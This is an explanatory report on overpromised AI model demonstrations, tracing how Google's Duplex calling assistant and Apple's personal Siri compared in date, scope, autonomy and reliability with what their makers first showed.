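# Overpromised AI Assistant Demonstrations: What Was Shown, What Was Delivered and What the Gap Means

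## What counts as an overpromised demonstration?

An overpromised demonstration is a public showing of a product that leads people to expect more than its maker delivers, or to expect it sooner. People now often make this complaint about AI assistants, the programs on phones, speakers and computers that take requests in ordinary language, because companies tend to present them months or years before anyone can use them. Two well-known cases are Duplex, the telephone booking assistant that Google presented in 2018, and the more personal Siri that Apple presented in 2024. Both companies eventually released working features.

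A demonstration is overpromised when users receive less than the company showed and said they would. The term implies nothing about the company's motives. Whether it applies depends heavily on wording. Filmmakers who plainly label their film as fantasy promise nothing that a later product could fail to deliver, but if they add "this autumn" or "in every country", they make a claim that anyone can check.

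### Assistants that answer and assistants that act

A chatbot asked for a table for four on Friday can suggest restaurants and list their telephone numbers, but the user still has to ring them. A language-based agent given the same request checks the calendar, contacts the restaurant, agrees a time and writes the booking down. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, interprets the request and picks an action. Ordinary software around the model performs that action and returns the result, and the model then picks the next one. This loop continues until the agent finishes the task or has to ask the user something. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same two parts as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act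 with.

Researchers define "agent" differently. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to do most of a task without its user, make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, change something in the world "rather than merely conversing with users", and adapt to new kinds of task. *ASTELD* (2026) also requires a memory that lasts from one session to the next. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a much broader definition, counting any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, which makes every chatbot an agent. A program that can only telephone restaurants would fail the Index's test of adaptability, but it counts as an agent in this report because it acts. Buyers can learn much more from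 the list of actions a company says its product will perform than from the word "agent" in an announcement.

Mistakes are also more serious when an assistant acts. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas an agent can do harm directly. For example, a bad booking is a commitment in the user's name, while a bad restaurant tip wastes only a minute of reading. An agent also relies on things its maker doesn't control, such as other companies' apps, the quality of a phone line and the patience of whoever answers. In a staged demonstration, the company can control all of these.

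### Five ways to show an assistant

In this report, a demonstration is a live or recorded showing of a system at work, arranged by the people who built or sell it. How much a viewer can learn from a demonstration depends on how much of it those people controlled.

Presenters have the least control in a live, unscripted demonstration, where a reporter or an audience member chooses the request and everyone watches the response. They can't leave out failures, but a handful of requests in one room is still a small sample.

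In a live, scripted demonstration, the presenter makes requests that the team has rehearsed. Lunenfeld (1998), who had worked at trade shows for the computer graphics industry, describes running a set series of routines in what the staff called "demo-mode", and recalls never having felt so in control of a digital system. The software may be entirely real, but the audience sees it do only what the staff know to be safe. Real software also does not mean that a product is on the way. Wagner and Capucciati (1996) designed a demonstration for the software company SunSoft that ran on the company's own technology, and in *Demo or Die* they describe it as mainly a marketing tool.

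A recorded demonstration shows a complete run from an earlier day. The footage may be genuine, but the makers chose which run to show, and viewers do not learn how many others the makers discarded. In an edited demonstration, the makers also cut out waits, speed up slow passages or join the good parts of several attempts, so viewers cannot tell how long the task took or whether any single attempt succeeded from beginning to end.

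A concept video is a film that shows how its makers intend a product to behave, and it needs no working software. *Concept Videos* (Landay, 2025), a lecture for design students at Stanford, distinguishes it from a "video prototype". A concept video tells a story about who would use the product and where, while a video prototype shows how a person would operate it. Even a video prototype may use only paper screens. Students making a concept video learn to show their solution at its best, which helps them explain an idea but makes the video a poor basis for judging a product.

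The classic concept video of an assistant is Apple's *Knowledge Navigator* of 1987, in which a professor talks with a computer agent that helps with his research. Dubberly (2007), one of its makers, recalls about six weeks of work, a production budget of about $60,000, a wooden model for the device and screens drawn on a video paint box. The team expected viewers to recognise the video as science fiction at once because the computer held a conversation, which computers did only in *Star Trek* or *Star Wars*. Ordinary products now hold conversations, so only a label can show viewers that a film of a talking assistant is fiction.

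Any of these demonstrations may involve a hidden human operator who does part of the work that the audience believes is automated. Someone may type the replies from backstage, or call centre staff may take over when the software falters. Researchers use the same technique legitimately in Wizard of Oz experiments, in which an unseen experimenter plays the part of a computer system so that designers can see how people would behave with it before anyone builds it. Some experimenters tell participants beforehand and others do not. In a commercial demonstration, the audience is deciding what to buy or whom to fund, and an undisclosed operator misleads them about what the software can do.

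### Working once and working every time

A successful demonstration is evidence of capability, meaning that the system can do the task at least some of the time. Customers also need reliability, which is how consistently the system does the task across repeated tries, varied requests and ordinary conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means that the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it copes when a tool fails or when a user says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety depends on how much damage its failures do.

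None of the four follows from capability. A voice assistant that only sets kitchen timers may do so without fail for years, while a far more capable one books a flight correctly on Monday and gets the same request wrong on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency illustrates the difference. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its tries, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails, because both get the same outcome every time. An agent that succeeds in half its tries scores 0.

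A recorded demonstration requires only one success, but someone who hands over a daily chore wants the agent to succeed every time. Suppose an agent completes a task in 30% of tries, and each try is independent. A team that films ten tries has a 97% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even an agent that succeeds in 90% of tries has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance of success in all k tries pass^k.

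How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who reviews its output but unacceptable when it works alone.

### The delivery gap

The delivery gap is the difference between what a company announced and what users got. Its four dimensions include date, scope (the tasks, languages, devices and places in which the feature works) and reliability, as defined above.

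Autonomy needs to be judged more carefully, because both users and the company's own staff may be helping the software, and users may never notice the staff's help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement. A common scale runs from a user who operates the agent at every step, through one who approves its decisions, to one who only observes. Help from users or staff can create a gap between the demonstration and the product, but extra approval steps do not prove that the technology failed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can change it without changing the model or its tools. For example, a cautious company may add a confirmation button to a system that could have gone ahead alone.

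An invented case shows how to apply the four dimensions. In June a company plays a recording in which a woman tells her phone to move her dental appointment. The assistant rings the practice, agrees a new time and updates her calendar. The company says the feature will reach all its customers by the end of November.

| Dimension | What the company showed or said | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Date | By the end of November | The end of the following May |
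| Scope | Any business that takes appointments by telephone | Dentists and hairdressers in twelve cities |
| Autonomy | The software makes the whole call | Staff take over 30 calls in every 100 |
| Reliability | One perfect call, and no figure | 85 requests in every 100 end with the right appointment |

A demonstrated feature can be delivered as shown, late, narrower, with human help, or never. These outcomes can overlap, and this feature is six months late, narrower, and delivered with human help. Its reliability is harder to classify because the company gave no figure, so viewers had to guess from one perfect call. The staff also make the software look better than it is. Suppose they take over 30 of every 100 calls and rescue 25 of them. Customers then see 85 requests handled correctly, but the software alone handles only 60. The gap in scope also depends on how the company worded its promise.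 If it had promised the feature in June "for dentists and hairdressers, in twelve cities at first", the same product would have no gap in scope.

### Vaporware

The older word for the extreme case is vaporware, a product that a company announces well before it exists in usable form and sometimes never releases. ITPro's *What is vaporware?* reserves the term for products that never arrive and excludes those that only miss a launch date. Time's 1986 article *Computers* used it more broadly, for anything "marketed before it exists", and applied it to Microsoft's Windows, which had just gone on sale after the company missed four announced dates. Windows went on to run most of the world's personal computers, so calling a product vaporware in this wider sense does not prove that it is impossible.

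The word "vaporware" is usually traced to 1982, when Ann Winblad, who ran an accounting software firm, asked Microsoft whether it was still developing Xenix, an operating system her products depended on. One of two Microsoft employees told her that it was basically vaporware. The newsletter writer Esther Dyson put the word into print in November 1983 and defined it as "good ideas incompletely implemented". In most versions of the story, the two men were engineers admitting that work on Xenix had stopped. *Vaporware* (2013), a blog post by someone who claims to have been one of about eight Xenix engineers, disputes both points. According to the blogger, the men worked in marketing and meant that nobody was working on a promised feature at that moment. The engineers finished what was probably that feature about a year later, and Microsoft kept Xenix going until 1987. The blogger was not at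 the meeting and is partly guessing. But the two accounts differ on whether the company had given up on a promise or had not got to it yet, which is the question that matters in later cases.

### Deceit, misjudgement or a change of plan

Deceit is one of three explanations for a delivery gap that often get confused. It means that the company said something it knew to be false. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls the systematic form of this "strategic misrepresentation" and classes it as lying. The lie may concern the present ("this is running now") or the future ("we will ship it in spring"), and a company can lie about one while being sincere about the other. In 1983 a start-up called Ovation Technologies demonstrated an office program at trade shows, and the press admired it. Its executives later revealed that the program had never existed. They had faked the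 demonstration to raise money to finish the program, so they lied about what they had but may well have meant to deliver it.

Developers can overpromise without lying, because people underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work usually runs late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. Software developers are prone to the same error because a prototype good enough to demonstrate is easy to make, as Time observed, and the months of reworking and retesting come afterwards.

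A change of plan is a separate case, in which the company meant what it said and might have managed it, but then chose another design, moved the staff elsewhere or decided that too few customers cared. Other announcements are conditional from the start. *Vaporware* considers it legitimate to announce a product that the company will build only if enough customers ask for it, provided that customers know this.

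Lateness fits all three explanations, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider whether the forecaster gains from an optimistic forecast and whether quick, clear feedback has taught the forecaster to do better. Weather forecasters have no reason to lie and learn daily from their errors, so their forecasts tend to be unbiased. Computer game makers release games often enough to know how long the work takes, yet they keep announcing dates that they miss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues interpret this as deception aimed at rivals' sales. A company announcing the first assistant of its kind has a strong motive to exaggerate and little experience to correct its forecasts. Both deceit and misjudgement are then plausible, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often difficult to separate in practice.

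Dated records from inside the company can settle more. The most useful are those showing the state of the software on the day of the demonstration, the uncut footage, and what the engineers told whoever approved the announced date. If a working version existed and the internal schedule gave the same date, the company probably misjudged how long the work would take. If the people who approved the film knew that no version could do what it showed, and presented it as real, that is deceit. A decision to switch designs, made after the announcement for reasons that arose later, points to a change of plan. The explanation may also change during a single case. If the invented company believed its November date in June, learned from tests in October that it could not meet it, and kept advertising it for another month, the announcement was a mistake but the last month of advertising was deceit.

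## What became of Google's telephone booking assistant?

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented Duplex on 8 May 2018 at I/O, the company's yearly developer conference. He played recordings of two calls, one to a hair salon and one to a restaurant. By November 2018, owners of Google's Pixel phones could use Duplex to book restaurants in four American cities. Salon bookings followed in October 2020. A system derived from Duplex now makes calls for users of Gemini, Google's current AI assistant.

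### What Google claimed in May 2018

Pichai told the audience that they would hear the assistant "actually calling a real salon". Google's written account was more cautious than the recordings. In *Google Duplex*, a post published the same day, Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained that Duplex could talk naturally only in "closed domains", meaning subjects narrow enough to explore extensively. It needed deep training in each domain and could not hold a general conversation.

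The post also disclosed that Duplex sometimes relied on human operators. It completed "the majority of its tasks" alone, but when it detected one it could not finish, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it signalled to an operator who could. Pichai's presentation did not mention the operators, so people who saw only the presentation had no reason to suspect that Duplex used them.

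The post gave a date only for tests of Duplex, which Google would start "this summer" for restaurant reservations, salon appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. According to the World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018), Pichai was in no rush to release the technology. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018), published two days after the presentation, called the service experimental and unfinished.

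### How the original system worked

People talk to each other less tidily than they talk to machines. They interrupt, correct themselves mid-sentence and leave out words that the listener can guess. Leviathan and Matias gave the example of "OK for 4", which can mean four people or four o'clock, depending on what someone said several sentences earlier. Background noise and poor phone lines also make the words harder to recognise.

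On each turn of a call, Duplex used speech recognition software to turn the other person's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence piece by piece and carries information forward, then produced a reply, and speech synthesis software read it aloud. Besides the text, the network used features of the sound, the history of the conversation and details of the request, such as the service the customer wanted. Google trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each task.

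Duplex's speech synthesis added the "hmm"s and "uh"s that made the recordings famous. It inserted them where it joined very different fragments of sound, or to show that Duplex was still processing. Duplex also varied how quickly it replied. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so at such moments it used faster, less certain models and could respond in under a tenth of a second, sometimes without waiting for the neural network. After a complicated sentence, it might pause longer than it needed to because an immediate answer sounded unnatural.

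The human-sounding voice also had a practical use. According to TechRadar (2018), businesses hung up on early versions that sounded too robotic, so the bookings failed. Google's representatives insisted they did not mean to fool anyone. The technology blogger John Gruber thought this was disingenuous, since the assistant's hesitations worked by making the listener feel that a person was calling, though he doubted that the trick did any harm.

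To train Duplex for a new kind of call, human operators first made the calls themselves and annotated them for the software to learn from. Duplex then made calls while operators steered it with buttons or took over the phone. According to TechRadar, it failed often at this stage. Once it reached the quality Google wanted, it made calls on its own but could still ask for help. Adding hair salons therefore took a good deal of extra work, even though Duplex could already book restaurants.

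### The dispute over the recordings

Reporters soon began to doubt that the two calls were genuine. Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* pointed out that neither business gave its name on answering or asked for the customer's contact details, and that neither recording seemed to have any background noise. Axios called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name immediately. Google would not identify the businesses, even after Axios offered a written promise of confidentiality. A spokeswoman declined to comment on whether Google had edited the calls, said she would check, and never answered.

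Google's post included a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating a meal that the system had booked. SlashGear's *New Google Duplex Details Keep Sneaking Out* (2018) recounts that the restaurant was identified from the food and decor as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reports that an employee there confirmed Google had called and made the reservation, and said Google had promised to keep the restaurant's name private. Bloomberg reported that Google had edited the recordings to hide the names of the businesses, which would explain the strange greetings.

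This is good evidence that Duplex had booked a table at a real restaurant. It is weaker evidence about the call in Pichai's presentation, because Google's post has a separate recording of the call that booked the engineers' meal. Nobody publicly identified the salon. SlashGear also suspected that Google had cut a notice, required by California law, that the call was being recorded. If so, the receptionist knew more about the caller than the audience could tell.

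None of this reporting found that Google had staged the calls. But the recordings were edited, and Google did not tell viewers what it had removed or how many other calls it had made, so the two successful calls revealed little about how often Duplex failed. Scott Huffman, the engineering vice-president for Google Assistant, which included Duplex, later conceded that the presentation "maybe made it look a little too polished".

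Critics objected that the people answering the calls appeared not to know they were talking to a machine. Within two days, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

### The press trials of June 2018

In late June, Google took over two restaurants, one in Mountain View and one in New York, and invited reporters to play the staff. *Data Sheet—Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018) describes simple requests, such as a table for four at nine the following Thursday. This was much better evidence than the recordings because the calls were live and the reporters could answer however they liked. Google still controlled the setting, though. It let nobody record the calls and did not demonstrate salon bookings.

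Duplex coped well with most of what the reporters tried. TechRadar's reporter tried to catch it out by asking for the first initial of the customer's surname. Duplex replied, "It's Hill", which was enough to complete the booking. Lauren Goode of Wired, whose account Gruber quotes, managed to confuse it. Goode refused a request for 7:30, offered 7:45, and asked about allergies and a high chair. Duplex repeated "7:30", and another voice came on and finished the booking. Goode assumed that this was still the software until a Google product manager explained that a person had taken over. Since a reporter looking for flaws missed the change, someone listening to a recording would probably miss it too.

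Google told the reporters that Duplex handled about 80% of calls by itself. In the rest, it alerted an operator, who joined the call or rang the business back. Gruber called this rate good for a demonstration but untenable for a product, because Google would need a large staff of operators to support a free service. He doubted that Duplex would ever be widely used.

Google staff were also playing down expectations by then. Nick Fox, a vice-president responsible for the Assistant, told reporters that Duplex was "quite a long way from launch" and that Google was discussing it far earlier than it usually discussed products. A small group of testers would first get calls to check businesses' holiday hours, then restaurant bookings later that summer. Haircut bookings would come last, and no date was given for them. Seven weeks earlier, Google's post had listed salon appointments among the tests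 due to start that summer.

### The public release and the people behind it

The launch came sooner than Fox's remark suggested. VentureBeat reports that Google launched restaurant booking in New York, Atlanta, Phoenix and San Francisco in November 2018, and in 43 states the following March. By then Duplex could call restaurants that had no partnership with Google. Users gave the party size, a time and an acceptable range around it. The Assistant tried online booking services first and telephoned only if that did not work. Google told Fortune (2019) that it left out seven states because it wanted to respect state and local laws, and gave no date for adding them.

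The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes the best-known independent test of the released product. In May 2019 its reporters tried more than a dozen restaurants in and around the San Francisco Bay Area over several days. Several refused because they took reservations only for groups of ten or more. The reporters secured four bookings, three of them through human callers. At one restaurant the caller ID read "Google Assistant" and the caller had an Irish accent. When the waiter asked the caller if he was a robot, he laughed and said he wasn't. Google later confirmed he worked in a call centre.

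The software made the fourth booking alone. The restaurant's manager asked it several times to repeat the date and the party size, then asked whether there would be any children. The software said it was booking for a client and was not sure. The manager thought the call had gone perfectly.

Google gave the reporters two figures. About 25% of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and a human intervened in about 15% of the calls that the software began. The share of calls that the software handled from beginning to end was therefore

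0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375,

or about 64%. People took part in the other 36%.

Four bookings by The New York Times suggested that humans still largely operated Duplex, as the newspaper concluded, but the sample is small and Google's figures do not support that conclusion. Two of the three human calls went to the same Tibetan restaurant on consecutive days, so Google may well have used a person for the same reason both times. The test is still valuable because it prompted Google to disclose how much of the work people did. A few months earlier, Google had declined to tell VentureBeat whether it would keep using human callers.

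People made some of the calls for reasons other than software failure. Google told The New York Times that it used people when it was unsure whether a business took reservations, or when it suspected that the user was a spammer. Fox added that the company was not trying aggressively to remove people, since that could make calls worse for restaurants. VentureBeat describes another case, in which Duplex passed the call to an operator on an unrecorded line after someone objected to being recorded. Operators also annotated transcripts for training, and The New York Times suggested that their calls might provide training data too.

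For these reasons, the 64% is a poor measure of what the software could do. A better measure is how often it got stuck after starting a call, which was 15% of the time, somewhat lower than the 20% Google had reported in 2018. The 36% is more relevant for judging the service against the presentation, because Pichai had shown software making calls, and more than a third of the service's calls involved a person.

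### What happened to the salon bookings?

Users waited almost two and a half years for the haircut booking feature, the more striking half of the original presentation. VentureBeat found in October 2020 that Google had quietly started offering it in the United States. Users chose a men's, women's or general haircut, gave a range of times, and could name a stylist. Engadget remarked in *Google's Duplex AI can book your haircut appointments* that the feature had taken two years to become practical.

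The reason for the delay is less clear. VentureBeat attributes it to technical difficulty but acknowledges that nobody outside Google knew how much difficulty there had been. Google had decided by June 2018 to start with restaurants, and during the pandemic it put more effort into checking shops' opening hours and stock. The delay could reflect technical difficulty, a change of priorities, or both.

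That same month, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* announced that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings and that 99% of its calls were now "entirely automated". This figure is not directly comparable with the 64% of 2019, because by 2020 Duplex was also calling businesses to check their opening hours, a far easier task than booking a table. Google had used these calls to make more than three million updates to its listings since the pandemic began.

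The overall share of calls the software handled alone depends heavily on the mix of calls. Suppose, hypothetically, that one call in ten was a booking and the rest were questions about opening hours. If the software handled all the questions alone but only 90% of the bookings, it would still handle 99% of all calls (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Google did not publish a separate figure for bookings.

| Date | Share without human help | Calls counted |
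|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 80% | Duplex calls before public release |
| May 2019 | 85% | Calls that the software began |
| May 2019 | About 64% | All calls, including those that people began |
| October 2020 | 99% | All calls, including checks of opening hours |

### From restaurant tables to general errands

Google also used the Duplex name for software that filled in forms on websites. It announced this version in 2019, starting with cinema tickets, and later added shop checkouts. 9to5Google reported that support would end in December 2022. Google said in a statement, which Android Police reproduced, that it would focus on the voice technology instead.

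The telephone service continued with less publicity. Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024) found it active in most of the United States and some other countries, where its tasks included general appointments and restaurant waiting times. In 2025 Google tested "Ask for Me", a feature that called nail salons and garages to collect prices and available times. The Decoder's *Google wants AI to make some of your phone calls* reported that the feature ran on Duplex. Google then added similar calls to its search engine for users across the United States. In Tom's Guide's *I couldn’t find a Labubu toy anywhere*, a reporter used them to find a scarce toy, though this was a single success on a simple question about stock.

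People still made some of the calls. In April 2026, Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, a help page for business owners, stated that calls about reservations, prices and business details "sometimes" came from "a manual operator". It did not give a proportion.

Two launches followed in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September, Google introduced Call for Me on its Pixel 11 phone. The feature could call a business, work through an automated menu and wait on hold while the user followed a live transcript. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) reports that users had to be in the United States, pay for a Gemini subscription and join a test version of Google's phone app. Google described the feature as an early experiment (TechSpot, *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*, 2026).

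On 17 November, Google made Tasks in Gemini free in six countries. In this mode the assistant carries out errands, including telephone calls in the United States. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) traces it to a test with selected users in May, so this time the free release came only six months after a limited trial. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) recounts an example from Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge, in which Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service for his family's minivan and put it in the calendar, all in under five minutes. Like the salon call of 2018, this is a single success chosen by the company.

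### What general language models changed

In 2018, Duplex could not apply what it had learned about restaurants to garages. Each new line of business required many new example calls, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), which draws on a history of the system that Google published that November. By 2022, Google was using LaMDA, one of its early general-purpose language models, on live calls. LaMDA handled unpredictable wording, while ordinary software tracked the conversation's progress.

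Gemini now works from a written description of the errand, including the alternatives the user would accept. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that Gemini 4 models handle the understanding, planning and conversation, instead of separately trained dialogue models. Specialist audio and timing models help the agent judge when to stop talking, which is difficult in a busy dining room, where a silence may only mean that the host is checking the diary.

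This design should better handle a counteroffer like Goode's 7:45, because a user can state beforehand that a later table is fine or that an outdoor one is not. It is also harder to test. Leviathan and Matias had kept Duplex to subjects small enough to explore thoroughly, but no team can try every errand that people might describe in their own words. Google's assistant can now attempt a much wider range of tasks, but the company has not given figures showing whether each works as dependably as a restaurant booking.

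The calling feature still works only for adults in the United States who use English and a personal Google account, and it calls only verified American businesses. Some states have further restrictions. According to a separate Google help page from April 2026, booking calls were still unavailable in five of the seven states excluded in 2019, but had become available in Kentucky and Texas. Gemini can pay for online purchases but cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, so the customer has to contact any restaurant that wants a deposit. Every call begins with a disclosure that an AI system is calling, and businesses can opt out.

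In 2018 a Google operator quietly took over when a call became difficult, whereas Call for Me lets the user take over. Under the instructions for Tasks, Gemini ends a call that goes outside the plan and reports back. Before dialling, it shows the user the number and the information it will share. This is less automatic than the calls Leviathan and Matias had envisaged, "completely in the background without any user involvement", but it is more open because users can see where the software stopped.

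### How large was the gap?

Google did fairly well on timing. It had promised tests for the summer of 2018 and no public release date, and restaurant bookings reached the public that November. The exception was salon booking, which Google had included in the promised summer tests but left without a date by June. Users got it in October 2020, a long wait for a feature that Pichai had shown apparently working, though Google missed no promised launch date.

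The gap in scope was large at first but has narrowed. Google's post named three tasks, but the first public version offered only restaurant bookings, in four cities. The present system can also call a garage or ask about stock, which goes well beyond what Pichai showed. Its availability is still limited by location, and more than eight years after the presentation, someone in London or Toronto cannot ask Gemini to phone for a table.

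The presentation misled people most about how autonomous the assistant was. Although Google's engineers disclosed the human operators on the first day, Pichai's audience heard two calls made without human help and was not told that other calls needed it. A year later, people were involved in about 36% of calls, in some cases as a precaution. Taking that precaution was sensible, and Pichai could have explained it in one sentence.

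Reliability is the hardest to judge, because Google's figures record how often the software managed without a person, not how often the booking was right. A fully automated call can still end with a table on the wrong night, and customers may have got exactly the right booking when an operator finished the call. GeekRadar notes that Google's latest account gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants. The million bookings by 2020 show that Duplex was a real product that people used, but without the number of attempts and mistakes, they don't show how often customers got the table they asked for.

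## Why did Apple's personal Siri arrive two years after it was shown?

Apple presented a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. Users received it 27 months later, on 14 September 2026. Apple says the software it filmed in 2024 worked but made too many mistakes to release, and that it had to replace the design to fix this. Google had dealt with a similar problem in Duplex by letting human operators take over difficult calls. Apple could hardly do the same, because the new Siri would search people's private messages and email, which Apple had promised never to retain or expose.

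### What Apple showed in June 2024

In the best-known part of the presentation, an Apple employee asked Siri when her mother's flight was landing. *Today, Apple Fixed Siri* (Pogue, 2026) recounts that Siri found the flight in an email from her mother, checked its progress online and displayed the updated arrival time, without the presenter opening an app. Apple also showed Siri finding the details of their lunch.

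Siri needs several steps to answer the flight question. It has to identify which contact is the user's mother, pick the right email out of thousands, read the flight details and look up the flight in a live tracking service. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong time, and a user who hasn't checked the email may not notice.

Apple (2024) promised three new abilities in its written announcement:

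- **Personal context.** Siri would draw on information stored on the device. A user could ask for "that podcast that Jamie recommended" without remembering whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email.
- **Onscreen awareness.** Siri would understand what the user was looking at. Someone who received a friend's new address in a message could tell Siri to add it to "his contact card".
- **App actions.** Siri would carry out hundreds of new actions in Apple's apps and other companies' apps, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a friend.

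Apple gave loose dates. Apple Intelligence, its name for its set of AI features, would arrive in beta (a public test version) that autumn, in US English. "Some features" would follow "over the course of the next year", but Apple did not list them. Apple wrote in the main text that Siri "will be able to" take hundreds of new actions, but in a picture caption that Siri "can now" take them. Anyone who read only the caption would have thought the feature already existed.

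Apple delivered the simpler parts of the Siri announcement promptly. In iOS 18, the iPhone software released that autumn, users could type to Siri, and Siri could answer questions about Apple's products.

### Selling the iPhone 16

Apple then advertised the missing abilities in a series of marketing campaigns and television commercials. *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia, describes them as a key selling point of the iPhone 16, which had few other major changes.

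In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey sees a man whose name she has forgotten. She asks Siri for the name of the person she met at a particular restaurant the month before, and Siri answers immediately. 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation* calls this an extremely impressive demonstration of personal context, but no customer could do it with the phone on sale.

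The commercial is harder to defend than the June presentation because someone watching a phone advertisement has good reason to expect the phone on sale to do what the advertisement shows. Developers go to WWDC to hear about unfinished software, and they know that dates can slip. Apple later paid $250 million to settle with iPhone buyers.

### The delay of March 2025 and the wait that followed

Apple had planned to release the features in April 2025. In February, Bloomberg reported that bugs and engineering problems had pushed them back to May. On 7 March, Apple announced a much longer delay (TidBITS, 2025). The features would now arrive "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence*. Apple also took down the video of the commercial, but 9to5Mac noted that the company kept promoting the features on its website with new disclaimers.

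The best account of the reasons comes from a private meeting that month, which people who knew what was said there described to Bloomberg. Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told the whole Siri division that the delay was "ugly", particularly because Apple had already shown the features in public, and that the marketing department's wish to promote them had made matters worse. He blamed quality, saying the technology worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time".

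The figure is second-hand, and Walker did not explain which requests Apple had tested or how it had counted successes. But he had little reason to understate his team's results, and the figure fits what others at Apple were saying. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, had told other executives in the preceding weeks that the features weren't working as advertised, and his concerns led to the delay. Walker also suggested that some of his staff might be relieved by the delay, since anyone using internal versions of the features had probably wondered whether they were ready.

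An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time is still far from reliable. A person who makes five requests a day would see an average of one failure a day. If each request is independent, all five would succeed on only about one day in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With a two-thirds success rate, that falls to about one day in eight.

In the meeting, Walker showed his staff that the software could find his driver's licence number, pick out particular photos of a child and embed content in an email. He compared the team to swimmers who had set a world distance record trying to reach Hawaii but had not got there.

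Apple's choice of priorities contributed to the wait, along with engineering trouble. Walker warned that even the new target, the following year's iPhone software, was uncertain, because Apple had commitments to other projects that might now be more urgent.

In June 2025 Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, confirmed that "in the coming year" meant 2026. MacTrast's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Tells Us Why Personalized Siri Isn’t Ready* (2025) predicted that the features would come in an update to iOS 26, the version due that autumn. That suggested spring 2026, when Apple usually issues its last large update before announcing the next version. Spring passed without the new Siri, and eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026) describes "repeated delays" before Apple presented it in June as part of iOS 27. However, Apple had publicly committed only to 2026, and it kept to that year.

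### Concept video or working software?

John Gruber, the blogger who had doubted that Duplex would ever be widely used, made the most influential criticism of Apple, a few days after the delay. He ranked product claims by how much outsiders can check:

1. The company demonstrates a feature, but nobody else may try it.
2. Reporters try it under tightly controlled conditions.
3. Anyone can try a beta version.
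4. The company has released it.

Gruber put the personal Siri features below the first level. He attended Apple's press briefings in June 2024, and Pixel Envy's *Rotten in Cupertino* quotes his recollection that Apple staff demonstrated many other Apple Intelligence features live but none of the personal Siri ones. He argued that Apple had been unwilling or unable to show them, even with its own staff following a prepared script on prepared devices. He concluded that the WWDC film was a concept video and the features were vaporware.

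Federighi and Joswiak rejected this three months later in an interview with Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal. "We were filming real working software, with a real large language model ..." Federighi said (MacRumors, *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'*, 2025). Semantic search finds items by meaning instead of exact words, so a search for a flight can find an email that mentions only an airline and an arrival time. Federighi said the trouble came "as you got off the beaten path". People can ask Siri for anything, every phone holds different data, and Apple could not make the software reliable enough in the time it expected.

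Federighi's claim that the camera had recorded real software and Gruber's claim that Apple had nothing it dared to run in front of reporters could both be true. Bloomberg, which called the film a video mock-up, reported that Apple had "a barely working prototype" when it showed the film. Such a prototype can still answer the one question needed for a film if the crew records enough attempts.

If Federighi is right, the film was a recorded demonstration rather than a concept video. "Vaporware" now fits only in its broader sense, since Apple eventually released the features.

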